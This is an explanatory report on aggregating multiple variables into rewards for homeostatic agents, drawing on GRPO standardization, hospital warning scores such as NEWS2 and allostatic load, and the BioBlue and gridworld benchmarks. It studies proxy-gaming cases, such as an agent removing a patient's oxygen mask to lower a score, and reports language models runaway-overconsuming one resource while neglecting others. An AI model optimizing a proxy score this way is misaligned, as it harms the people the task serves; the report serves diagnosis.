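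| Plan | Temperature | Glucose (mmol/L) | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, standardizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5 °C | 5.04 | 1.20 | −0.07 |
| B | 38.0 °C | 5.03 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| C | 38.5 °C | 5.02 | −0.82 | −0.35 |
| D | 38.5 °C | 5.00 | −0.82 | 0.23 |

Plan A brings the fever down to the edge of the tolerance band, and it is clearly the best plan if the program adds the penalties before standardizing. If the program standardizes each penalty separately, plan D ranks first, although it does nothing about the fever. The plans' glucose levels differ by at most 0.04 mmol/L, or 4% of the tolerance, but the program divides these differences by their tiny standard deviation, which makes them as large as the differences in temperature.

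If the glucose differences are only measurement noise, they favour different plans in different groups and average out, so learning is slower but not biased. If cooling actually raises glucose by 0.04 mmol/L every time, the differences don't average out, and the agent learns not to treat the fever.

The noise grows as the agent regulates more of its variables well. If an agent has ten uncorrelated variables and nine are steady at their set points, those nine account for 90% of the variance of the combined advantage it trains on, even though they need no correction.

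*RAGEN-2* (2026) supports part of this inference. It shows that in GRPO with a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation puts a lower limit on the error in the estimated gradient. That limit is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the limit, other things being equal. Adding the penalties first is therefore not a complete solution either. Once every variable is close to its set point, the total hardly varies, and GRPO scales the remaining noise up to a standard deviation of one. Standardizing over a batch that includes many states reduces this problem, because some of those states will have larger deviations.

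A variable stuck far from its set point has the opposite problem. If all four plans leave glucose at 15 mmol/L, they all receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group's average turns it into zero. The result would be the same if all four left glucose at 5 mmol/L. Adding the variables' penalties together before subtracting the average doesn't help, because the subtraction still removes any penalty that is the same for every plan. The agent cannot learn to lower glucose until it tries a plan that changes it.

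A capped penalty, like the one in the valve controller, can fail to register even a successful attempt. Without a cap, lowering glucose from 15 to 12 mmol/L cuts the squared penalty from 100 to 49, which is a strong signal if the program adds the penalties before standardizing. Standardizing each penalty separately would also register this improvement, but would give it no more influence than a change from 5.04 to 5.00 in another group.

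A designer who wants separate standardization could limit the damage by raising the small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives a default of 0.000001, which is far too small to suppress ordinary noise. If the penalties are in squared tolerances and the constant is 0.1, the glucose differences in the table become negligible and plan A wins again. A constant of 0.1 works here only because the designer divided by the tolerances first.

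### A separate learner for each variable

Another way to avoid adding rewards is to train a separate learner for each variable. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared such an agent with one that learns from a single drive function. Both agents searched a grid for four resources, each of which replenished one internal variable. In the modular agent, each variable had its own network, which learned the long-run value of each action for that variable alone. The agent added up the four values for each action and chose the action with the highest total.

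The modular agent reached its set points sooner and needed almost no random exploration, perhaps because each learner was "dragged along" by the others' choices. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, far above its set point of 5. The modular agent kept regulating the other three, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the aggregation rule. The single network used Keramati and Gutkin's formula with $n=4$ and $m=2$, so its drive was the square root of the summed fourth powers. The modular agent applied the formula to each variable separately, which gives the squared deviation. With one variable fixed 15 units from its set point and the other two on target, correcting the remaining variable from a deviation of 1 to 0 earns the single network

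$$\sqrt{15^4+1}-\sqrt{15^4}\approx0.002,$$

whereas the corresponding learner in the modular agent earns 1. The fixed variable all but removed the single network's reward for looking after the others. A single network trained on a plain sum of squares would not have had this problem.

All four variables in the experiment had a set point of 5, started at 0.5 and fell at the same rate, so the learners' values were comparable and the experiment did not test unequal scales. The values would not be comparable if one learner regulated temperature in degrees and another regulated glucose in mg/dL. Switching the glucose learner from mmol/L to mg/dL multiplies its rewards and action values by 324, so the agent makes the same mistake as one that adds the penalties.

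Separate learners do solve a related problem, which is that a single network predicting the total value may fit the large numbers well and the small ones badly. When a network predicts only temperature, large glucose values don't affect its fit. Each network can also standardize its own predictions during training without affecting the others, as long as the program converts them back before adding them. Otherwise, the glucose learner can have as much influence when glucose is 5.01 mmol/L as the temperature learner has when temperature is 41 °C.

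Dulberg and colleagues suggest that another learning agent could adjust the weight of each drive as circumstances change. That agent would need its own reward, and whoever defined it would have to decide how much glucose deviation is as bad as one degree of fever.

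## What medical scores show about combining vital signs

Every day, hospitals combine measurements in breaths per minute, degrees and millimetres of mercury into scores, and they can check those scores against what happened to their patients. This tests whether a way of combining variables tracks harm, a test that formulas for artificial agents mostly lack.

### Points for each vital sign

In 2019 the National Health Service in England made the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) compulsory for adults in acute hospitals. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes how it works. A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and gives each sign 0 to 3 points according to the band in which it falls. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the total can reach 20.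 The bands for breathing rate and temperature come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

| Points | Breathing rate (per minute) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 or below | 35.0 or below |
| 1 | 9–11 | 35.1–36.0 |
| 0 | 12–20 | 36.1–38.0 |
| 1 | – | 38.1–39.0 |
| 2 | 21–24 | 39.1 or above |
| 3 | 25 or above | – |

Converting readings to points removes their units, as dividing by a tolerance does. Points are coarser, because the score changes only when a reading crosses into another band. A rise from 20 to 21 breaths per minute adds 2 points, while a rise from 25 to 45 adds none. High and low readings can also score differently at the same distance from the set point. A temperature of 35.0 °C, 2 °C below the set point in the running example, scores 3, while 39.0 °C, 2 °C above it, scores 1, as does the example's fever of 38.5 °C. Glucose is not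 part of the score.

A total score of 1 to 4 requires an assessment by a nurse, 5 or 6 requires an urgent review by a clinician trained in acute illness, and 7 or more requires an emergency team.

A patient who breathes 25 times a minute and is normal in every other way has a total of 3. By the total alone, a nurse would assess the patient and decide whether to call anyone. The total would still be 3 at 45 breaths per minute, because no sign can contribute more than 3 points. A single abnormality therefore can't bring the total to the 5 needed for an urgent review. A second patient with a breathing rate of 21, a pulse of 111 and a temperature of 38.1 °C scores 2, 2 and 1, which is enough for an urgent review even though each reading is at the mild end of its band.

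To close this gap, the designers added a separate rule that a score of 3 for any one sign triggers an urgent review, whatever the total. A doctor would therefore usually see the first patient too.

### How much the separate alarm adds

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) tested the alarm in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, using 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. They looked for deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions within 24 hours of each set. When one sign scored 3 and the rest scored 0, the odds of such an event were 0.26 times the odds at a total of 5. When one sign scored 3 and another scored 1, for a total of 4, the odds were 0.53 times those at a total of 5.

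Those figures are close to a quarter and a half, as expected if each extra point doubled the risk regardless of which signs the points came from. Risk did roughly double with each point in this range. At the same total, patients with a 3 in one sign had a somewhat higher risk than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If the doubling held for all totals, the risk would be

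$$r_0\,2^{\,s_1+s_2+\dots+s_7}=r_0\prod_{i=1}^{7}2^{\,s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of points from item $i$ (the six signs and extra oxygen) and $r_0$ is the risk at a total of zero. Adding points therefore amounts to multiplying risks. A product of deviations falls to zero when one variable is on target, but this product does not, because a normal sign contributes a factor of 1.

Adding a separate alarm for any single score of 3 to a total-score threshold of 5 would have raised calls to doctors from 220 to 307 a day, and events caught from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. That is roughly 1,000 extra calls for each extra event, compared with about 74 calls per event under the total alone. The Royal College of Physicians cited this result in 2017 when it stopped treating a single 3 as equivalent to a total of 5. Its *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) classes a single 3 as low to medium risk, though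 it still requires an urgent review on the ward.

Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, got a similar result in Birmingham. They used the first score of each day and left out patients with a decision against resuscitation. Of 258,678 scores, 580 were followed within 24 hours by a death or an intensive care admission.

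| Alarm rule | Alerts | Events caught | Patients to assess per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | 52 |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 21,833 | 288 | 76 |
| Total of 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 | 84 |

The separate alarm produced about 400 extra alerts for each extra event it caught. Lowering the threshold to 4 produced about 250, so it would be the better choice for a hospital that wanted to catch more events. Most alerts were false alarms under all three rules. Even with a threshold of 5 and no separate alarm, 98% of alerts were not followed by an event.

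The total caught 46% of events in Birmingham and 94% in Portsmouth. The Portsmouth figure is higher partly because Jarvis and colleagues counted an event as caught if any reading in the previous 24 hours would have triggered an alert. A low total is only partly reassuring outside hospital, too. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* covered 36,865 requests in Norway, and 75 of the 197 patients who died within a day had totals between 0 and 4.

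Some hospitals call an emergency team when any one sign passes a limit, such as a pulse below 40 or above 120, instead of using a total score. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, tested 44 such systems on 2,245,778 sets of readings from Portsmouth. The original NEWS had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88 on these readings. AUC is the probability that a set of readings that preceded an event has a higher score than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A NEWS total of 7 or more caught 44.5% of events. The single-sign systems caught between 19.6% and 71.2%, but every one that caught more events than NEWS did at 7 also raised more false alarms.

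Some members of that team had helped to develop or validate NEWS. However, *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared five point-based scores on 1.5 million American hospital stays, and NEWS again came out best.

Single-sign limits did better in an emergency department in Oslo, where Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues studied 1,586 urgent cases (*NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, 2020). The hospital's limits were much more extreme, including a breathing rate below 8 or above 40. They had an AUC of 0.57 in predicting deaths, against 0.62 for a NEWS2 total above 6. In predicting critical care in the emergency department, their AUC was 0.69, about the same as for the NEWS2 totals. The hospital summoned a specialist team when a patient exceeded the limits, which may have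 made critical care more likely for those patients.

Jarvis and colleagues also suggest more extreme limits for the separate alarm, perhaps at the point where the risk matches that of a total of 5. The existing limit for low temperature already meets this standard for cardiac arrest, since patients at 35.0 °C or below had a higher risk of it than patients with a total of 5. A 3 for any other sign did not carry a significantly higher risk than a total of 5. Even in a score that predicts well, the same number of points therefore doesn't always represent the same harm.

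### Counting readings in a high-risk range

A score can be even coarser. *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015) scored each vital sign 0 if normal and 1 if abnormal. Only the standard NEWS performed better than this binary version, but the binary version could mean considerably more work for staff.

Researchers who study long-term health use similar counts, called allostatic load, to measure strain across several systems of the body from biomarkers such as cholesterol, blood pressure and stress hormones. *Allostatic load and frailty do not covary significantly among older residents of Greater Poland* follows the original method, which covers ten biomarkers. A person gets one point for each biomarker whose value falls in the riskiest quarter of the sample, so the score runs from 0 to 10.

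Such counts predict deaths. *Allostatic load and subsequent all-cause mortality* analysed 8,113 members of a British birth cohort, of whom 132 died. Before adjustment for other differences, people with 3 or 4 points died at about twice the rate of people with fewer, and those with 5 or more at 3.6 times the rate. Because so few people died, the estimates are rough, and the 3.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.5. The count gives every biomarker the same point, but some were more closely linked to death than others. People who died were more often in the high-risk group for inflammation and blood glucose, for example, but not for the hormonal system.

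The cut-offs strongly affect who gets those points. *Relationship of Serum Vitamin D Concentrations and Allostatic Load* scored the same people with fixed cut-offs and with quartiles. The table gives four of the biomarkers, including glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood glucose over recent months.

| Biomarker | Fixed cut-off | High-risk by fixed cut-off | High-risk by quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
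| Waist-to-hip ratio | Above 0.90 (men) or 0.85 (women) | 62.7% | 18.8% |
| Albumin | Below 38 g/L | 10.4% | 24.3% |
| Resting heart rate | 90 or more | 10.0% | 23.8% |
| Glycated haemoglobin | 6.4% or more | 5.4% | 15.3% |

Switching between fixed cut-offs and quartiles reclassifies at least 44% of the people on waist-to-hip ratio alone, and it also changes how much each biomarker counts. If a share $p$ of people get a point, the variance of that point is $p(1-p)$, and a biomarker with a small variance does little to separate one person's total from another's. Waist-to-hip ratio has 4.6 times the variance of glycated haemoglobin with fixed cut-offs, but only 1.2 times with quartiles. The choice of cut-off implicitly weights the biomarkers, much as the choice of unit weights the variables in a sum of squares.

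That study related the scores to vitamin D, not deaths, so it does not settle which method predicts harm better. But quartiles have a clear disadvantage because they tie each person's score to the rest of the sample. If everyone's blood glucose rose by 2 mmol/L, nobody's score would change. *Allostatic load as a predictor of all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, which also took its cut-offs from quartiles, concludes that the count predicts deaths in the Scottish population but leaves open how well it predicts an individual's risk.

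### Distance from a healthy population

Alan Cohen and his colleagues avoid cut-offs by using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of readings is. *Complex systems dynamics in aging* illustrates this with body size. Among American adults, a height of 140 cm is about as rare as 194 cm, but a weight of 133 kg is much rarer in someone 140 cm tall than in someone 194 cm tall.

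The method measures distance from the average of a reference group. A whole population includes sick people, so *Homeostatic dysregulation proceeds in parallel in multiple physiological systems* uses a younger, healthier group. The reasoning is that healthy bodies resemble one another, while unhealthy ones can differ in many ways. *Statistical Distance as a Measure of Physiological Dysregulation Is Largely Robust* (Cohen, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that the exact choice of biomarkers makes little difference.

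In *Composite Measure of Physiological Dysregulation as a Predictor of Mortality*, researchers calculated the distance for 3,279 members of long-lived families and their relatives, using participants under 60 as the reference group. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with a 42% higher death rate, even after they adjusted for age and for an index of 85 disabilities, diseases and symptoms. Adding such measures also improved predictions of who would die.

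The distance evidently contains information that the 85-item index, a simpler summary of health problems, misses. But because the two use different data, testing whether the allowance for correlation helps would require comparing the distance with a plain sum of the same biomarkers' deviations. The 42% also isn't comparable with the 3.6-fold difference for allostatic load, which is between the highest and lowest groups and isn't adjusted for existing illness.

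Allowing for correlation stops overlapping biomarkers from counting twice, as it did for the two thermometers. However, according to *Robust Physiological Metrics From Sparsely Sampled Networks*, the method assumes that the readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, and it has had mixed success in wild animals.

The distance also treats readings above and below the average alike, so an unusually favourable cholesterol level can raise it as much as an unfavourable one. The same distance can also carry different risks for different people. *Optimal Versus Realized Trajectories of Physiological Dysregulation in Aging* used data from the Framingham heart study and found that women became dysregulated faster than men, but the same increase in dysregulation raised men's risk of death more.

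### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

A score that predicts harm can still mislead an agent that tries to lower it. The original NEWS gave 3 points for an oxygen saturation of 91% or below, but doctors aim for 88 to 92% in some patients with chronic lung disease, who retain dangerous amounts of carbon dioxide if they receive too much oxygen. According to the Royal College of Physicians, users warned that the score could encourage staff to give these patients oxygen to bring the reading back to normal, which could make them seriously worse.

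NEWS2 therefore has a second oxygen scale for these patients, meant to make the score safer to act on. The scale gives no points between 88 and 92%, and 3 points for 97% or more on extra oxygen. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* tested the change on 48,898 admissions of patients at risk of this problem. The new score predicted deaths within 24 hours slightly less well than the old one, with an AUC of 0.860 compared with 0.881.

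The 2 points for extra oxygen could cause the opposite mistake. The score includes them because patients who need oxygen are at greater risk. Suppose a patient on the standard scale has a saturation of 96% with a mask and 94% without it, and all other signs are normal. The total is 2 with the mask and 1 without it, so an agent that minimized the total would take the mask away.

Some versions of allostatic load have a related problem. *A systematic review and empiric examination of the conceptual and analytic overlap* calculates eight versions, some of which count a biomarker as high-risk even when medication has brought it under control. This makes sense for prediction, because needing medication is a sign of illness. But an agent that minimized the count would gain nothing by treating high blood pressure, because blood pressure would still count as high-risk after the treatment worked.

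Lowering a reading can also be harmful in itself. Riccalton et al. (2025) note the concern that a warning score may prompt staff to correct an abnormal reading that may be part of a healthy response to illness. A moderate fever during an infection is a possible example.

Vital signs usually go wrong together, which helps explain why the total predicts so well and why a crude 0-or-1 version predicts almost as well. But an agent can change one sign without changing the others. Cooling a patient with an infection from 39.1 to 38.0 °C lowers the total by 2 points, but it doesn't treat the infection, so the risk may fall much less than the score suggests. The agent's reward is also uneven because the score uses bands. Cooling from 41.0 to 39.2 °C leaves the total unchanged, while cooling from 39.1 to 39.0 °C lowers it by 1 point.

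Even people who respond to these scores with good judgement may not prevent much harm. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, which proposes a rival system, cites a 2021 Cochrane review. The review concluded that warning scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions.

Finally, hospital records show how dangerous a reading is after staff have responded to it. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) covers 35,991 sets of out-of-hours readings from a respiratory unit in Nottingham. Among sets with a total score of 3, staff arranged an urgent review for 2.8% of those where all 3 points came from one sign and 0.4% of the others. If staff in Portsmouth behaved similarly, some patients in the study by Jarvis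 and colleagues may have survived because staff responded to one extreme reading, which would make such readings look safer than they are. Jarvis and colleagues raise this possibility but could not measure it.

For an agent, the error could be much larger. If nurses always corrected low glucose within minutes, their records would show few deaths after low readings. A designer who set the tolerance from those records would make it too wide, and the agent would stop giving the treatment that had kept the patients alive.

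## How a wrong scale hides the neglect of a variable

An agent neglects a variable when it leaves that variable outside its tolerance band, even though it could correct it without disturbing the other variables too much. A tolerance taken from misleading hospital records can cause this neglect, and the designer may not notice because a wrong scale distorts the agent's score as well as its behaviour.

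### How neglect goes unnoticed

A learning agent has to estimate how much each action will lower its loss, and a small term can disappear in the error of those estimates. Take the program in which the laboratory switched to mg/dL and nobody converted the glucose tolerance. At 38.5 °C and 8.0 mmol/L, both variables are 3 true tolerances from their set points, but temperature contributes 9 to the squared loss and glucose contributes 2,916. Suppose a neural network predicts the loss after each action with a typical error of 1%, or about 29. Cooling by 0.5 °C lowers the loss by only 5. If the errors for different actions are independent, the network rates cooling above doing nothing about 55% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. With the tolerance converted, the total is 18 and a 1% error is 0.18, so the network would almost never get this comparison wrong. A developer who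 checked the predictions would find them 99% accurate in both cases. (Readability crowded out accuracy in the translation models for a related reason.)

Capping the penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the same program limits the total penalty to 10 per step to keep learning stable. With the unconverted tolerance, the glucose penalty alone reaches the cap when glucose is 0.18 mmol/L from its set point. Beyond that, the agent gets the same score at 37 °C as at 41 °C. Converting the tolerance helps only partly, because the penalties for 38.5 °C and 6.0 mmol/L add up to 10, so any higher temperature at that glucose level gets the same score.

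The opposite unit error makes a band too wide. Suppose the designer correctly converts the glucose tolerance to 18 mg/dL, but the sensor still reports mmol/L. The band now extends 18 mmol/L on either side of 5.0, so the agent receives no penalty at 20 mmol/L. It receives none for low glucose either, because the lower edge of the band is below zero. The penalty chart stays at zero, just as it would if the agent regulated glucose perfectly.

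A band that suits each member of a group can also be too wide for the group as a whole. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, warns that a large discrepancy between men and women may disappear when a designer splits it into many small discrepancies between individuals. For example, if an agent tolerates pay gaps of up to 3% and a firm pays each of 1,000 women 2.9% too little, every penalty is zero, even though the women together lose the equivalent of 29 salaries.

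Some variables cause harm only after the training episode ends, so the harm isn't measured. Suppose glucose rises by 0.1 mmol/L per hour from 5.0, and each episode lasts 8 hours. Glucose ends every episode at 5.8, inside its band, but would leave the band two hours later. Longer episodes may not solve this. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a penalty 10 hours away counts for 0.24% of an immediate one. To make it count for half, the designer would have to raise the discount factor to about 0.9988.

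The last problem occurs when the designer evaluates the agent with the same total used to train it. In the earlier case of limited effort, the agent with the unconverted tolerance started 3 tolerances away on both variables and left temperature at 38.0 °C, two tolerances too high. Its score fell from 2,925 to about 4, an apparent improvement of 99.9%. An agent that brought both variables to the edges of their bands would score 325 on this scale, about 80 times worse. With the tolerance converted, the second agent scores better, with 2 against the first agent's 4.

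### Two needs in a gridworld

A published total can leave a reader just as unsure what went wrong. In the gridworld benchmarks that Pihlakas built, agents move around a map of 5 by 5 squares and need food and water. They score points for eating and drinking and lose points when they have had too little or too much of either. Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three network designs. He trained every combination from scratch 100 times, for about a million steps each time, and then tested it for 100 episodes of 400 steps. The map changed between episodes.

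For comparison, he included a random agent, a set of hand-written rules and the language model GPT-4o-mini, which had only one test episode per benchmark. The table shows average scores, with the range across the three network designs.

| Agent | Food, no upper limit | Food, with a target range | Food and water, with target ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −184.37 to −182.10 |
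| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −184.61 to −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −184.56 to −184.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

With two needs, all nine trained agents did slightly worse than the random one. The task is feasible, since simple rules scored 16. But the published tables combine the scores, so they do not show whether an agent failed at eating or at drinking, or whether it consumed too little or too much. The environment records these scores separately.

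Both needs probably went unmet, because each score for two needs is close to twice the score for one. An agent that handled one need as well as the rules do and failed the other as badly as GPT-4o-mini would score about −85, and none of the averages is near that. This inference would be wrong if failing a single need could lower the score by much more than 93 points.

The results also don't show that bad scaling caused the failure. The learning agents failed just as badly with food alone, when they had no second need to balance. DQN could evidently find its way to food, since it nearly matched the rules when more food was always better. A2C collected less than the random agent even then, so it may have failed to learn. A scaling error within a single need is still possible, because the reward for eating and the penalties for hunger and overeating also have to be scaled against each other.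 Testing that would require changing their ratio and retraining the agents.

Adding another objective makes the total score even harder to interpret. When Pihlakas put gold coins on the map, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from −185.50 to −169.05. The model may have met its needs a little better, or it may have collected coins while still neglecting both needs.

Averaging over trials can also hide failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. If the good trials scored 16 and the bad ones −185, the average would be about 6, which looks like a slightly weaker success.

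### Neglect when the scales match

Equal scales do not guarantee that an agent will look after both variables. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two language models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to keep two numbers near a target of 100. At each step, the model chose how much to consume of two resources, each of which raised a different number. Both numbers then moved up or down at random by a few units.

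The two numbers had the same penalty-free band and the same penalties. The program reported a separate reward for each, so no aggregation rule could favour one over the other. Resources were unlimited, so correcting one number never left less for correcting the other. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

With a single number to regulate, both models mostly succeeded. With two, both sometimes pushed one number far past its target, often after a long period of sensible choices. Three of GPT-4o-mini's runs show the pattern:

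| Run | Lasting overconsumption begins | First number at step 100 | Second number at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | Step 67 | 3 above target | 131 above target |
| Trial 4 | Step 42 | 5 above target | 227 above target |
| Trial 6 | Step 31 | 3 above target | 10,978 above target |

In trial 6, the model raised its consumption of the second resource by 5 units at almost every step, until it was consuming 325 units at a time. In other runs, a model stopped correcting a number that had drifted away by chance, and in one run it stopped correcting both numbers.

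Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates. They chose runs that illustrate the kinds of failure and published the logs so readers could calculate the rates themselves. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of neglect can happen, but not how often it does or whether newer models behave the same way.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four hypotheses, which they did not test. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, even after it has stopped making sense. When uncertain, they may assume that more is better. Their original training may have added up different rewards linearly, so doing well on one of them was often enough. Or a long, repetitive task may gradually shift the models' internal state. Only the third hypothesis concerns an aggregation rule.

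The models may also have trouble doing nothing. They could raise a number but not lower it, so when one was too high, they had to wait for it to fall by chance. They managed to wait when there was only one number.

Another *BioBlue* task shows how a plain sum can completely hide neglect. The model had 10 units per step to divide between two resources, and the reward for each extra unit fell as the stock of that resource grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with 1,076 of one resource and 154 of the other. In another, GPT-4o-mini finished with 125 and 1,105, despite a hint in its instructions to balance the two. With the same hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a third run with 659 and 571. All three pairs add up to 1,230, but the total reward is higher for the balanced run because of the diminishing rewards.

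In the discussion of their blog post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta recommend reading individual runs instead of averages, because failures begin at different steps and the model may overconsume either resource. If the first resource ends 200 above its target in half the runs and the second does so in the other half, the averages show both 100 too high. A reader would conclude that the model moderately overconsumes both resources, which happens in none of the runs.

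### Tests that tell the causes apart

The simplest way to find neglect is to report how long each variable spends outside its band, separately for every run. An agent that holds the body at 38.0 °C with glucose on target is outside the temperature band 100% of the time, however good its total is. This report still has several weaknesses:

- It treats 37.6 °C and 41 °C alike, so the designer should also report the largest deviation.
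- It uses the designer's own bands, so a band that is too wide produces a reassuring 0%.
- It does not show whether the agent could have done better. A simple hand-written controller, like the one in the gridworlds, can provide a comparison.

A variable can briefly leave its band without anything being wrong. An agent that needs food and water has to let one need wait while it attends to the other, and Pihlakas points out that switching at every step would waste most of its time. The designer has to decide how long a variable may stay outside its band, because an alarm for every excursion would produce many false alarms, as the single-sign alarm did in hospitals.

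Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, also proposes measuring the share of runs in which a language model starts pursuing one objective at the expense of the rest, and the step at which it starts. A program could flag a run when the model departs from a simple hand-written rule by favoring one objective for more than a set number of steps, but it would miss shorter periods of neglect.

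It also helps to judge behaviour by criteria that the reward does not contain. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simulated driving, and the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They kept these criteria out of the reward, so bad scaling could not hide these violations. Such a list covers only the failures someone thought to include.

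These reports show that something is wrong, but not whether the scale is the cause. One check is to change a variable's unit, convert its set point and tolerance, and see whether the agent behaves the same way. Before training any agents, the designer can check that the loss ranks a sample of states in the same order in both units. It is then worth training several agents in each unit, because even agents trained in the same unit differ by chance. A difference between units that is larger than chance suggests that nobody converted one of the numbers, or that the network learns poorly from larger readings. This test cannot detect a tolerance that was wrong to begin with, because converting a tolerance of 8 °C to 14.4 °F does not change its actual size.

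To catch such a mistake, the designer can tabulate the exchange rates and show them to an expert. The next table gives the extra glucose deviation that an agent with a squared loss would accept per degree of cooling when changes are small.

| State | Tolerance converted | Tolerance not converted |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 °C, 6.0 mmol/L | 2 mmol/L per °C | 0.006 mmol/L per °C |
| 38.5 °C, 6.0 mmol/L | 6 mmol/L per °C | 0.019 mmol/L per °C |
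| 37.5 °C, 9.0 mmol/L | 0.5 mmol/L per °C | 0.0015 mmol/L per °C |

A doctor would probably object to the last column at once, although the weights in the code might look harmless. Designers seldom work this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars. All eight research teams that described how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions for ending an episode. Without these details, a reviewer could not calculate the exchange rates or check whether slow harms fall outside the episode.

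The table describes the loss as written, so it does not show any rescaling by the learning algorithm. Experts may also find it hard to judge such small changes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has experts compare whole sequences of behaviour instead, and measures how closely the reward function's ranking agrees with theirs. In its test environment, a thirsty agent cannot eat, so neglecting water also leads to hunger. This method misses harms that do not occur in the sequences the experts see.

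Another option is to remove a variable from the loss, retrain the agent and see what changes. In the program with the unconverted glucose tolerance, both variables start 3 tolerances from their set points. With three units of effort, the agent leaves temperature at about 38.5 °C whether or not temperature is in the loss, so the test reveals the neglect. With four units, the agent has one left after correcting glucose, and temperature ends at 38.0 °C if it is in the loss and 38.5 °C if it isn't. The test then suggests that temperature matters to the agent, even though the agent still leaves it well outside its band.

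Removing a variable can also change nothing even when its scale is right. This happens when the variable stays in its band without help, or when it duplicates another, as with two thermometers measuring the same body. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) notes that removal tests are also limited because several different reward definitions may remain technically workable at the end.

The designer can also push a variable out of its band and time the recovery. Suppose an agent can remove one tolerance of deviation per hour. If the designer raises only temperature, to 38.5 °C, it returns to the edge of its band in 2 hours even when the glucose tolerance is wrong, because the agent has nothing else to correct. If the designer also raises glucose by 3 tolerances, an agent with correct scales can bring both variables to the edges of their bands in 4 hours. An agent with the wrong glucose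 scale corrects glucose first and takes about 5 hours to bring temperature to the edge of its band. The designer should therefore push variables together as well as separately, in both directions, and late in a run as well as early. In *BioBlue*, a test in the first 30 steps would have missed the lasting failures in trials 2 and 4. A good recovery time also does not rule out slow harm after the test ends.

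Halving and doubling each tolerance shows how much the agent's choice depends on its exact value. In the earlier choice between cooling by 0.5 °C and lowering glucose by 0.5 mmol/L, the agent cools first unless the ratio of the glucose tolerance to the temperature tolerance falls below 0.77. Halving the glucose tolerance or doubling the temperature tolerance reduces the ratio from 2 to 1, so the agent still cools first. Doing both reduces it to 0.5, so the agent lowers glucose first, a change that testing one tolerance at a time would miss.

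A result can also stay the same when the tolerances are changed and still be wrong. If the glucose tolerance is 18 times too small, the ratio is 0.11. Doubling the glucose tolerance and halving the temperature tolerance raises it only to 0.44, so the agent lowers glucose first throughout the test. Larger changes, by factors of 10 or 100, would reveal the error. If those also have no effect, the learning algorithm may be cancelling the tolerances, or the cause may be unrelated to scale.

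When a language model regulates variables through a conversation, the history of its own actions may also cause it to neglect one. The correct choice in *BioBlue* depends only on the current numbers, so Pihlakas proposes running the model without a record of earlier steps. If the neglect disappears, the history probably contributed to it. If the neglect remains, the history may still have contributed in the original run, because a number far above its target shows earlier overconsumption, and the model may continue the trend. Starting the model with both numbers near 100 would remove that evidence, but it would also remove the long series of steps that preceded the failures.
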